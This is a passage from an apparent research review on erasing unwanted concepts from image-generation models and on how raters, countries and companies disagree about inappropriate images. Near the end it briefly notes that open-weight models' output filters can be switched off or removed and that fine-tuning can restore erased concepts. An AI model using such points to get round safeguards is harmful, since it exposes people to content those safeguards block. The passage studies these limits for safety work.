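| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Generation X | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Generation Z | 0.97 | 1.28 |

The wording of the question mattered about as much as who answered it. Men's average rose by 0.39 when the question was about other people, more than the 0.23 gap between men and women. The gaps between groups also narrowed, so raters may partly agree on what offends others even when they don't share the reaction. I2P's phrase "might be offensive" is closer to the question about others, which produced higher scores.

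Raters trained in safety policy and automatic classifiers also disagreed with each other. Rastogi's team compared the trained raters' majority verdict with those of two classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. Each of the three labelled between 24% and 34% of the pairs unsafe, but all three agreed that a pair was unsafe in only 9% of cases. They agreed that it was safe in 51% and split on the remaining 40%. All three labelled 17% of the sexually explicit pairs unsafe but under 4% of the pairs involving bias or stereotypes, where the 637 raters often saw harm that the trained raters and the classifiers had missed.

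People disagree more about the images in DIVE than about images in general. The pairs come from a contest to make image models produce unsafe pictures, and contestants had submitted each one as unsafe. For most topics, Rastogi and colleagues then picked the pairs on which the submitter and five policy raters were most evenly split. The figure of 0.24 therefore describes borderline cases. People would presumably agree far more about a random sample of landscapes and portraits.

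The group differences are also small compared with the overall disagreement. A Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater 57% of the time, counting ties as half. The group association index divides agreement within a group by agreement between its members and outsiders, so 1 means that membership makes no difference. The index was 1.04 for women and 1.12 for Black raters. It was higher for some narrower groups, including Black raters of Generation Z, at 1.39. But raising an agreement of 0.24 by 39% gives only 0.33, so even people who share an ethnicity and a generation would still disagree about most borderline pictures.

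Group membership can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi's team simulated ordinary safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each tended to flag between 24 and 28 of the 450 bias pairs that the other raters passed, so changing who rates the images would change about 5% or 6% of the verdicts on this kind of content.

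Raters also left 5,372 comments, which Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Just a strange pic*. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters ticked "violent" because the paint looked like blood. Four ticked "not harmful", and one commenter pointed out that the liquid was described as paint. The raters disagreed over whether that description made the image acceptable. This complicates using DIVE to judge erasure, because raters judged the prompt and image together, while erasure changes only the image.

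Even raters who object to the same picture may have different reasons. For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, raters ticked sexual content 19 times and stereotyping 18 times. Drawing the secretary in less revealing clothes might resolve the first complaint but not the second.

Commenters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times in all. Nearly half of those mentions were about violent images, and the next largest group was about images that raters had marked as not harmful. Distorted faces, a common fault of image models, frightened some people. Under the wording behind I2P, a picture that causes anxiety is inappropriate, so raters who marked frightening images as not harmful were evidently using a narrower standard. A third of the raters left no comments, so the comments are better evidence of the range of reasons than of how common each one is.

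### How far countries disagree

DIVE's raters all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, according to Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. For a wider comparison, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of content. Participants read a description of a post, then wrote down how large a fine the person who posted it should pay and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once. The researchers combined the two answers into a severity ranking for each country. The table gives the median rank of the content in four broad categories, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least:

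| Category | US | Brazil | India | Vietnam | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | 5.5 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 18.5 |
| Violence | 23 | 27 | 43 | 40 | 43 |
| Sexual content | 32 | 39.5 | 30.5 | 43.5 | 21.5 |
| Spam and abuse of the platform | 59.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 61.5 |

Americans and Brazilians ranked violence as more severe than sexual content, while Egyptians and Indians ranked sexual content as more severe. These countries therefore differ in which content they consider worse, as well as in how strict they are.

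The differences are larger for individual types of content. The countries' ranks for adult sexual activity were up to 43 places apart, and for mutilated human bodies up to 39. For 18 of the 66 types, the gap was at least 33 places, half the length of the list. These figures compare the highest and lowest ranks among eight countries, and each type received only about 100 ratings per country, so sampling error probably inflates them.

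Countries agreed fairly well across the whole list, with correlations between their rankings from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). They agreed most on the most and least severe content, and all ranked clickbait last or second to last. They disagreed mostly about the middle of the list. An exception was content that sexualises minors, which some countries ranked up to 45 places higher than others.

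Jiang's participants judged descriptions, and two people may picture very different things when they read "adult sexual activity". Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) showed people images instead. For *Multi3Hate*, they translated the captions of 300 memes and asked at least five native speakers in each of five countries whether each meme was hate speech. They took the majority verdict as the country's answer.

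On average, two countries gave the same answer for 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed on 78%, and the United States and India on only 67%. All five countries agreed on 44%. One meme was a picture captioned "just in time for new year in Cologne". Only the Germans labelled it hate speech, presumably because they remembered the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015 and the dispute over refugees that followed.

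Bui's team also formed random groups of five from all the countries together, and two such groups agreed on 79% of the memes. Grouping people by country therefore raised the rate of disagreement from 21% to 26%. The increase is statistically significant, but most of the disagreement would have existed without grouping by country. The researchers then asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India to explain the gap between those two countries. About 85% of their explanations involved social norms, history or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. The rest concerned ambiguity or translation. The 85% figure is probably too high, because people asked to explain a difference between two cultures may be inclined to find a cultural reason.

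A picture of the same gesture can have different meanings in different countries. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on 25 gestures in 85 countries. Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States but can be obscene in parts of Vietnam, particularly to women. The "OK" sign can be a homophobic insult in Turkey. Ten of the 25 gestures have a harmless or friendly meaning in the United States.

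These judgements are less uniform than such examples suggest. For each of 288 combinations of gesture and country, about five people from the surrounding region chose a label ranging from "hateful" to "not offensive". At least one person objected to the gesture in 221 combinations, and at least one found it inoffensive in 165. People from the same region therefore disagreed with each other in at least 98 combinations, about a third. The researchers also asked whether others might take offence, which tends to produce more objections than asking about people's own reactions.

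Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, built a much larger collection of scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but offend people in one region. A language model wrote 10,709 prompts based on documented symbols, gestures and practices, and native speakers from each region confirmed the harm. Another language model scored a description of each scene for harm from 0 to 10. The average score was 7.74 when the model was given the role and background knowledge of an anthropologist from the region, and 6.92 when it was not. On prompts that would be harmful anywhere, the two scores were nearly the same.

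For the East Asian scenes, the model gave an average rating of 7.67 with notes on East Asia, 7.45 with no notes and 7.16 with notes on Europe. The average rose only when the notes matched the region, so it is unlikely that the role simply made the model harsher.

The scores still come from a language model, not from people in those regions. Jang and colleagues also removed symbols whose meaning people dispute, so we can't tell from their results how many people in a region would object to a given scene. They mostly measured gaps in knowledge, and a judge who learns what a symbol means locally can correct the score. But Egyptians and Americans presumably know what violence and sex are, so more information wouldn't necessarily make their rankings more alike.

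How much of the variation in people's ratings does culture account for? Saakyan and colleagues went through 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both where raters came from and their demographics. DIVE and Jiang's survey were among them. They fitted statistical models that, leaving out some details, start from

$$\text{rating} = \text{average} + \text{rater's strictness} + \text{item's severity} + \text{error}$$

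and then tested whether knowing a rater's cultural zone (a group of countries with similar values in a worldwide survey) improved the fit. It did in six of the eight datasets. But on average it explained only about 5% of the differences in strictness between raters, and age, gender and ethnicity together explained about the same.

That 5% may understate how much culture affects ratings of particular images, because the formula gives each rater a single number for strictness. If Egyptians score sexual content higher than Americans do and violence lower, the two differences largely cancel out and the formula shows little effect. Saakyan's team therefore also looked at single items. They estimate that about 10% of the items in these datasets are unsafe by the standards of some cultural group but would probably be rated safe if no one from that group were among the raters.

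### What laws and image services prohibit

Some of these differences have become law, so an image model available in Germany, India and Canada is subject to different rules in each country. German criminal law prohibits the symbols of certain banned organisations. In India, a 1989 act protects members of disadvantaged castes and tribes from atrocities, and courts have ruled on which acts count as caste insults. Canada's Combatting Hate Act, which received assent in June 2026, specifies hate and terrorist symbols. Jang and colleagues drew partly on legal sources for their symbols.

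Companies also differ in what they prohibit. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the published rules of Stability AI, OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe as they stood in mid-2024. All five prohibited hate, violence, explicit sexual content and "shocking" images. OpenAI and Midjourney also prohibited non-explicit nudity, which the others didn't mention. Three of the five listed self-harm, and only OpenAI listed politics and health.

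The same word may mean different things in different rules. Riccio and colleagues point out that what shocks people varies with culture and personal experience, so a ban on "shocking" images leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it.

To see how companies applied their rules, the researchers entered 161 prompts into Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (through a Microsoft service) and three Stability AI models. Most prompts asked for a realistic picture of a person who might face social stigma. The services censored 24% of the 805 attempts, usually by rejecting the prompt.

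| Subject of the prompt | Models that blocked it, out of five |
|---|---|
| Online sex worker | 5 |
| Visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum | 5 |
| Breastfeeding baby | 4 |
| Pole dancer | 4 |
| Person with anorexia | 4 |
| Obese person | 2 |
| Mafia boss | 0 |
| Assassin | 0 |

Riccio's team argue that most of the published rules should have excluded the mafia boss, since they prohibit illegal activity. That is debatable, because a portrait of a mafia boss need not show a crime. The treatment of breastfeeding is harder to defend, because breastfeeding is legal and healthy, and none of the published categories obviously covers it. The researchers suspect that American Puritanism, with its emphasis on sexual modesty, influenced this treatment. Their audit can't test that explanation, because it included no services from countries with a different tradition.

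A company's written rules didn't determine what its models would draw. Stability AI made three of the five models. One of them, Stable Diffusion 3, was the strictest of the five about physical appearance, while another, Stable Image Core, blocked none of those prompts. Every model rejected any prompt that contained the word "nude", including one for a new version of Modigliani's painting *Reclining Nude*. Yet the Stability AI models and Midjourney produced some artistic nudes when the prompt named a work such as Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* without using that word, so the filters were apparently reacting to the word more than to the picture. Riccio and colleagues didn't repeat prompts with different starting noise, so some results may be due to chance in cases where a filter checked the finished image.

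All the prompts returned thousands of results on Google's image search, where adults can switch the filter for explicit pictures on or off. The same person might want it on for a school project and off for a life-drawing class. Schramowski and colleagues similarly compare a professional artist with a four-year-old child, and they gave Safe Latent Diffusion four strengths to allow for such differences. In their tests with nudity, the medium setting tended to produce a bikini and the stronger ones something more like a dress. The weakest may not remove nudity from an oil painting, which would suit the artist but not the child's parents.

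## The argument that one erased concept cannot fit every definition

Anyone who erases a concept has to decide what belongs to it, and the surveys above suggest that many users would decide differently. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, object to ESD for this reason. They accept that fine-tuning takes less computation than training a whole model, but write that it is "constrained in its ability to account for diverse definitions of inappropriateness". They would rather leave the model able to draw unwanted content and tell it during generation what to avoid, because users can change that instruction.

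Brack and colleagues give erasure only that one sentence of criticism. Their experiments used a single definition throughout and no erased model, so the objection rests on reasoning and not on a result. Spelled out, the reasoning is probably this:

1. People's definitions of inappropriate content differ.
2. An erasure fixes one target in one set of weights.
3. A fixed target cannot match definitions that conflict.
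4. Making a separate model for each definition is impractical.

If all four premises hold, an erased model will fail some of its users. The point about separate models comes from a passage on filtering the training data, which requires retraining from scratch for every new definition. Brack and colleagues don't repeat the point for erasure, and it may not apply there.

The word "constrained" could also refer to two different problems. The first is incomplete coverage, where the edited model still generates some images that are inappropriate under a given definition. A developer can reduce this problem by erasing more, though in practice erasing an image means that the model generates it much less often. The second is conflict between definitions. If an image is inappropriate under one definition but acceptable under another, erasing it fails the people who hold the second definition and keeping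 it fails those who hold the first, so no choice of what to erase satisfies everyone.

### Content that the erased word misses

Gandikota and colleagues measured coverage by running several edited models on I2P and counting flagged images in each of its seven categories. They erased "nudity" from some models and Safe Latent Diffusion's default 20-term phrase from another. The phrase begins with "hate, harassment, violence" and also includes nudity, blood, drug use, theft and weapons. The table gives the inappropriate probability for ESD-u.

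| I2P category | Unedited model | "Nudity" erased, η = 1 | "Nudity" erased, η = 10 | 20 terms erased, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

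Erasing "nudity" at the usual strength cut the number of images flagged as sexual by more than half, but the number flagged as violent by only 14%. False alarms make this difference look smaller than it is. If the detectors flag 9% of harmless images and miss no sexual or violent ones, the true reductions are about 73% and 18%. This edit would be far too narrow for a developer who wanted to remove violence as well as nudity.

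Erasing the longer phrase worked much better on the categories that erasing "nudity" had missed. The proportion of flagged images in the shocking category fell from 0.52 to 0.16, and in the sexual category it was 0.17, about the same as after erasing "nudity". A longer phrase therefore partly answers this part of the objection, but detectors still flagged about a quarter of the images from the violence prompts, even though the phrase names violence, blood, weapons and brutality.

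Some of these reductions have little to do with the meaning of the erased words. Harassment fell by half when Gandikota's team erased only "nudity". At η = 10, erasing "nudity" reduced illegal activity to 0.16, further than erasing the long phrase that names illegal activity, drug use, theft and vandalism. An edit that strong also lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary objects by a third, so it probably changes pictures in general, including many that the detectors would have flagged.

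In the paper's table, the 20-term edit beats Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting in three of seven categories, and both average 0.19. Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting beats ESD at η = 10 in all seven. A caption in the paper wrongly states that the 20-term edit and ESD at η = 10 win these comparisons in every category.

A later comparison makes coverage look harder to achieve. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 ("NSFW" means "not safe for work"). They started from the same broad wording as I2P, about images that might offend or cause anxiety, and narrowed it to three themes: nudity, violence and horror. They described the themes with 14 words, such as "genitalia", "corpse" and "distorted face". Each method erased one theme at a time and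 then all 14 words together. A model that answers questions about images counted what was left, and the researchers calculated the share removed:

$$\text{erasure proportion} = \frac{N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}$$

If the unedited model produces 200 violent images and the edited one 50, the erasure proportion is 75%. A negative value means the edit increased the number of unwanted images. The table gives the results on I2P for most of the methods. Each of the first three columns shows how much erasing a theme reduced the number of images with that theme.

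| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror | All 14 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 64% | 18% | 2% | 6% |
| ESD-x | 42% | 40% | 17% | 10% |
| UCE | 65% | 65% | 5% | 23% |
| Anchor mapping | 47% | 79% | 27% | 28% |
| MACE | 65% | 57% | −14% | 33% |
| SalUn | 81% | 76% | 36% | 62% |
| AU | 72% | 94% | 45% | 71% |
| Negative prompt | 83% | 95% | 74% | 74% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 97% | 99% | 90% | 92% |

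MACE uses masks to find the concept in example pictures and suppresses it there. SalUn identifies the weights that matter most for unsafe pictures and retrains those. AU trains the text encoder while searching for prompts that would bring the concept back. The last two rows of the table list controls applied during generation.

All the methods in the table did worst on horror when they erased a single theme. Chen and colleagues suggest that nudity and violence involve concrete things, such as body parts and blood, while horror depends on mood, atmosphere and symbols. Naming a concept for erasure doesn't help much if the model has no compact representation of it. Nearly all of these methods appeared in papers that tested them on nudity, so their published scores are a poor guide to how well they would work under a broader definition.

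The result for ESD-u in the last column is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment. Erasing 14 words removed 6% of the unwanted images in the test by Chen and colleagues, while erasing 20 terms halved the average in the test by Gandikota's team. The two tests used different detectors. Chen and colleagues also used each method's general settings for every theme, and they suspect that this lack of tuning hurt ESD-u most. I2P results for longer descriptions therefore depend heavily on choices unrelated to how anyone defines inappropriate images, and neither study isolates which choice matters.

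The breadth of the chosen word also matters. Chen's team gave the unedited model one word at a time as a negative prompt and checked which other unwanted images disappeared. "Violence" removed all the unwanted images from prompts about violence, 74% of those from prompts about fights and 70% of those about weapons, but only 39% of those about blood. "Weapons" removed all the unwanted images from prompts about weapons, 13% of those about violence and none of those about fights. These figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, each comparison probably used 20 images or fewer. A negative prompt also only steers the model away from a word during generation, which is not the same as erasing it. Still, two developers who both think they are removing violence could get quite different models if they choose different words.

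Some content may be impossible to erase, whatever words are used to describe it. Chen and colleagues left hate and extremism out of their tests because such content depends on context and often has no distinctive look. In their example, a prompt about discrimination produces an ordinary picture of a person. If the offence lies in a caption, or in what viewers know about an event, there may be nothing in the picture to erase.

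Erasing a word can also remove too much. Chen's team measured how much each nudity edit reduced exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks compared with exposed feet, armpits and bellies. ESD-x reduced the more intimate parts by 10 percentage points more than the others. ESD-u reduced both groups about equally, even though very few people's definition of inappropriate content includes bare feet.

### Definitions that disagree about the same image

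Erasing more concepts covers more of what people consider inappropriate, but each concept may be one that somebody wants to keep. The 20-term phrase includes blood and weapons, and a history teacher illustrating a battle needs both. I2P scores don't reflect this, because the detectors apply one definition and count every flagged image as a failure.

Three imaginary customers of the same image model could each define inappropriate images differently. The maker of a children's app wants to block sexual nudity, artistic nudity, war injuries and drug use. An art school wants to block only sexual nudity. A news illustrator wants to block both types of nudity but needs to draw war injuries and drug use.

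| Content | Children's app | Art school | News illustrator | Errors if erased | Errors if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual nudity | Block | Block | Block | 0 | 3 |
| Artistic nudity | Block | Allow | Block | 1 | 2 |
| War injuries | Block | Allow | Allow | 2 | 1 |
| Drug use | Block | Allow | Allow | 2 | 1 |

Three customers and four types of content make 12 decisions, and an unedited model gets 7 of them wrong. Erasing all nudity would leave 3 errors even if the edit worked perfectly, because the art school would lose its life drawings and the children's app would still get war injuries and drug use. Erasing all four types would fix the app's problem but leave 5 errors, because the art school would lose three types it wants and the illustrator would lose two.

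No other choice gets below 3. If $k$ of $n$ customers want to block a type of content, erasing it causes $n - k$ errors and keeping it causes $k$. The smallest possible total is

$$\sum_{\text{types}} \min(k,\ n - k)$$

which here is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Only unanimous types contribute nothing. Better training, a longer phrase or a more precise method can bring a model down to this minimum but not below it.

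The errors may not be equally serious. Suppose showing someone an unwanted picture is $w$ times as bad as withholding a wanted one. The total harm is then $2w + 1$ for erasing nudity and 5 for erasing everything, so the broader erasure is better once $w$ exceeds 2. A developer who worries mainly about children could reasonably choose it. The five remaining errors would all be wanted pictures withheld from the art school and the illustrator.

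The formula proves that some error is unavoidable, but how much depends on how often people request disputed content. In the example, if all four types are equally common, a single model gets at least 25% of the decisions wrong. If 70% of the requests are for sexual nudity and 10% for each of the other types, the minimum falls to 10%. Most requests to an image model are presumably for landscapes, pets and logos, which all three customers would allow, and including these would lower the minimum further.

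The same minimum applies to a model retrained on filtered data, or to an output filter with one setting for everybody. It applies even to Safe Latent Diffusion if a company uses one list of unwanted concepts for all customers. The conflict comes from applying one fixed rule to everybody, and erasure is one of several ways to do that.

An edited model still responds to its prompt, so customers who ask for different things can get different pictures from the same weights. But a child and an art student who both type "nude statue" will get the same kind of picture unless the model receives some other input that distinguishes them. A children's app could add its own instruction to every prompt, but then the definition of an inappropriate image is in the instruction rather than the weights, and the weights must still be able to produce the statue for the art student.

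### Content that almost everyone rejects

Different definitions still agree on some content. In the example, all three customers reject sexual nudity, and erasing it harms none of them. The clearest real case is sexual imagery of children. A developer who prevents a model from producing it doesn't have to weigh legitimate customers' definitions against each other.

Some makers of open-weight image models, whose weights anyone can download, seem to choose their targets this way. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the precautions behind the company's FLUX.2 models. The company filters its training data and then fine-tunes the models in several rounds, "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model", to prevent sexual imagery of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. On its hosted service, Black Forest Labs also filters hate, violence,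 gore and self-harm, but it doesn't list these among the targets of the fine-tuning. This is roughly the division suggested by the worked example, in which content that hardly anyone defends is suppressed in the weights and more disputed material is left to adjustable controls.

People who agree on what to erase can still disagree about which images count. Whether an intimate picture is non-consensual depends on whether the person shown agreed to it, and viewers can't tell that from the picture. In tests for Black Forest Labs, human reviewers considered factors such as whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. A model trained to avoid such pictures would probably also fail to produce a nude portrait for an adult who wanted one of themselves.

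The same conflict over definitions arises when developers filter training data. Black Forest Labs removes several categories of nude and pornographic material, partly because a model could combine features of lawful pictures into an unlawful one. Many people would accept the loss of lawful adult nudity for that purpose, but an art school might not. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes the narrower measure of keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in the training data.

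### A separate edit for each definition

An ESD edit costs only a few dollars, so the premise that separate models are impractical is much weaker for erasure than for retraining, although each version still needs testing. A company also needs only one version for each definition, not one for each user, and a few versions may remove most of the errors. In the example, a second model lowers the minimum from 3 errors to 1. The children's app gets a model with everything erased, and the other two customers share one whose only error is over artistic nudity. A third model removes that error.

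Customers could also share one network, each installing a different selection of SPM's modules. Stability AI lists "safety LoRAs" among the measures it applies to models before release. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small trained addition to a network, similar in form to SPM's modules.

Recent models make this kind of customisation easier. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), released in October, has 5.6 billion parameters and includes a base version intended for fine-tuning. Tools for training LoRAs supported it from the first day. Its image generator takes up 11.2 GB at 16-bit precision, so ten copies would fit on an ordinary laptop's disk. The expense of making another version is no longer a serious obstacle, although low-cost training doesn't guarantee effective erasure, as ESD's poor results on an earlier Flux model show.

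Separate versions still have to reach the people they are meant for. The operator of a children's app can choose the strictest version, and a child using the app can't replace it, so publishing a more permissive version for art schools doesn't harm that child. But someone who wants the erased content can download the art schools' version too, so however many versions a developer publishes, a determined user is limited only by the most permissive one.

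If some people want a kind of content and others would rather not see it, a developer can publish versions of the model with different concepts erased. But when it wants nobody to make the content, it has to erase the concept from every version. A company that keeps its weights private can also give each customer a different model, but it has less need for erasure because it can run filters and other controls that users can't remove.

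### When users have the weights

The strongest argument for fixing a definition in the weights is that people who download a model can switch off any other safeguard. Gandikota and colleagues cite an August 2022 online tutorial on how to remove Stable Diffusion's output filter in five seconds.

Ideogram 4, an image model whose weights are also public, comes with two filters from an outside company, one for prompts and one for generated images. According to Ideogram's *Safety*, this screening is off unless the user sets up the filters. Ideogram tells anyone who hosts the model to use these filters or equivalent ones, but a private user can ignore this instruction.

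In the comparison of 13 methods, Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting removed 92% of the unwanted images on I2P, more than any of the edited models. But Chen and colleagues warn that such controls may be unsuitable for open-source models, because users can bypass them. For a model on a user's own computer, the relevant comparison may be between AU, which removed 71%, and no protection.

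Companies that publish their weights do change them before release. Stability AI writes that if its testers find a harmful capability, it fine-tunes the model further "to remove those concepts prior to any release". In the year to April 2025 it tested whether any of its models could produce sexual imagery of children and found no problems, so its report contains no measurement of how well the removal works on this content. Ideogram filters its training data and then trains the model to produce less NSFW content even when a prompt explicitly asks for it, but it also gives no figures on how well this works.

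Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside testing company, to attack its models and several competitors' with about 3,800 prompts. The fine-tuning reduced successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The company reports that its released models had less than a tenth as many weaknesses as other popular open-weight models. These results cover only the two kinds of content the company chose to suppress, so we can't tell from them whether the same approach would work for horror or hate.

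None of the three companies describes its fine-tuning in enough detail to compare it with ESD or UCE. Some also target a broader range of images than others. Ideogram reduces NSFW content in general, so an art school that runs Ideogram 4 with the filters off may still struggle to generate a nude. The objection from Brack and colleagues applies directly to Ideogram, but less to Black Forest Labs, at least where its fine-tuning affects only the images it was meant to prevent.

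A definition in published weights is also hard to correct. Black Forest Labs points out that a developer can't withdraw every copy of a model if someone finds a weakness after release. The same is true if the developer chose the wrong definition, or if opinion about what is inappropriate later changes, so copies with the old definition will stay in use.

However, users can change the weights themselves. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make harmful fine-tuning harder, but its tests did not measure this. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that fine-tuning can reintroduce a concept even after it has been perfectly filtered from the training data. For disputed content, the ability to retrain a model partly eases the conflict between definitions. An art school with some technical help could train life drawing back into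 a model that had lost it, but someone who only knows how to download and run the model would have to accept the developer's definition.

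## Erasing more: longer descriptions, many concepts and damage to other images

If the erased concept is narrower than someone's definition of inappropriate content, the obvious remedy is to erase more. ESD did better on most I2P categories when it erased a 20-term phrase than when it erased "nudity" alone. Later methods erase more than ESD did, some by searching for what the first edit missed and others by erasing dozens of concepts at once. Researchers have also learned more about how these edits affect images they were not meant to change.

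### Erasing what the first edit missed

A single word often covers less than people mean by it. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the example of violence, which includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, all of which look quite different. Even the word "nudity" produces mostly female nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from that word, NudeNet found 89 female body parts and one male one. This probably explains why erasing the word works less well on male nudity. On I2P, UCE cut the number of exposed female parts from 204 to 37, but male parts only from 56 to 27.

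Gong's own method, RECE, got these counts down to 8 and 10. It starts with a UCE edit to the key and value matrices, then looks for an embedding $c'$ that makes the edited matrices produce what the original ones produced for the erased word, $c$:

$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c' \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over all the edited matrices. Like UCE's objective, this one has an exact solution. RECE then erases $c'$ as if it were another unwanted word and repeats the process.

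The second term limits the damage. In the earlier toy example, UCE changed the row (2, 1) to (2, 0), so "Van Gogh" gave 2 instead of 3. The shortest embedding that gives 3 again is (1.5, 0). Erasing it means mapping it to 2, which conflicts with keeping the output for "art", at (1, 0), at 2. The best compromise lowers the output for "art" to 1.54. With λ = 1, RECE instead finds (1.2, 0), which recovers less of the concept but lowers the output for "art" only to 1.80 when erased.

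For nudity, Gong's team stopped after three rounds. The embeddings they found after that no longer produced nude images, so erasing them would have damaged the model without any benefit.

They also erased eleven terms together: hate, harassment, violence, suffering, humiliation, harm, suicide, sexual, nudity, bodily fluids and blood. The table gives the percentage of I2P images that a retrained version of the Q16 detector flagged.

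| I2P category | Unedited model | ESD-u | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 54.5 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 8.6 |
| Shocking | 42.1 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 9.7 |
| Violence | 40.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 14.2 |
| Self-harm | 35.5 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 8.5 |
| Hate | 21.2 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| Harassment | 19.7 | 6.4 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| Illegal activity | 19.4 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| All | 35.6 | 12.2 | 15.6 | 8.5 |

RECE reduced the number of flagged images by 76%, and some of the 8.5% of images still flagged may be false alarms. Violence was the hardest category to suppress, even though the list includes violence, harm and blood. The list doesn't mention illegal activity, yet images in that category fell by more than two thirds. Perhaps the edit changed images in general, but Gong's team did not report interference for this run, so we don't know how much the extra coverage damaged other images.

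ESD removed 66% here, far more than the 6% it managed with 14 words in the comparison of 13 methods.

*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) replaces the word "nudity" with 20 sets of prompts. This improved most of the methods it tested but made little difference to ACE, which already removed over 93% of explicit content.

### Keeping many edits apart

Erasing concepts one after another can make a model forget things it should keep, while training on all of them together makes the edits interfere with one another. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a separate LoRA module for each concept, then merges the modules.

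The text encoder mixes information between words, so the other words in a prompt also carry traces of the unwanted word. Stable Diffusion could still draw a puppy after the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt. Before training the modules, MACE therefore edits the matrices so that the surrounding words have the same effect as if the prompt had named something generic, such as "sky" instead of "airplane".

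Each module then trains for 50 updates on eight pictures of its concept, mostly at the later denoising steps. The early steps produce only a vague face that could be anyone's, so focusing on the later ones helps erase Bill Clinton without also erasing Bill Murray.

Averaging the modules would let each one act on every prompt. Instead, MACE solves for one matrix $W^*$ that imitates each module only on the words it was meant for:

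$$\min_{W^*} \sum_i \sum_j \lVert W^* e_{ij} - (W' + \Delta W_i)\, e_{ij} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert W^* p_k - W p_k \rVert^2$$

$W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ is the matrix after the first edit, and $\Delta W_i$ is the module for concept $i$. The $e_{ij}$ are embeddings from prompts about that concept, and the $p_k$ are embeddings to preserve.

The main test erased 100 celebrities and tried to keep 100 others. An automatic celebrity detector judged the pictures.

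| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Modules averaged | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Modules merged with the formula | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, trained mostly on later steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Older methods did much worse at this scale. After ESD-u erased 100 artists' styles, the CLIP score for those artists fell from 29.6 to 19.7, but it fell almost as far for 100 artists the method was supposed to keep, from 28.9 to 19.6. MACE kept the second group's score at 28.6, though it erased the first group less thoroughly (22.6). MACE's results still declined as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could limit attempts to erase thousands of concepts.

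Tu and colleagues, whose 64-concept test appeared in the discussion of cost, noticed that erasing many people damages the model's idea of a person. To form SuPLoRA's groups of related concepts, they use CLIP, and a language model then names each group's parent, such as "bird" for "macaw". The module that a group shares changes a layer's output like this:

$$\text{output} = Wh + ABh$$

$h$ is the input, $A$ is trained, and $B$ stays frozen. Tu's team chooses $B$ so that $Bh$ is close to zero for descriptions of the parent concept. Suppose $h$ is (1, 0) for the parent "bird" and (1, 1) for "macaw", and $B$ is (0, 1). Then $Bh$ is 0 for "bird" and 1 for "macaw", so training $A$ can change the response to "macaw" without affecting "bird".

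In their ablation, freezing $B$, even at random values, gave most of the benefit. An ordinary module left 56.5% of the other objects recognisable. Freezing $B$ at random values raised this to 59.9%, and choosing the values carefully raised it to 61.5%.

Tu and colleagues also varied how much they erased. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the 100 objects the model was supposed to keep.

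| Erased concepts | MACE | SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| 10 objects, 10 celebrities | 81.3% | 87.0% |
| 20 objects | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| 20 objects, 20 celebrities | 59.1% | 73.9% |
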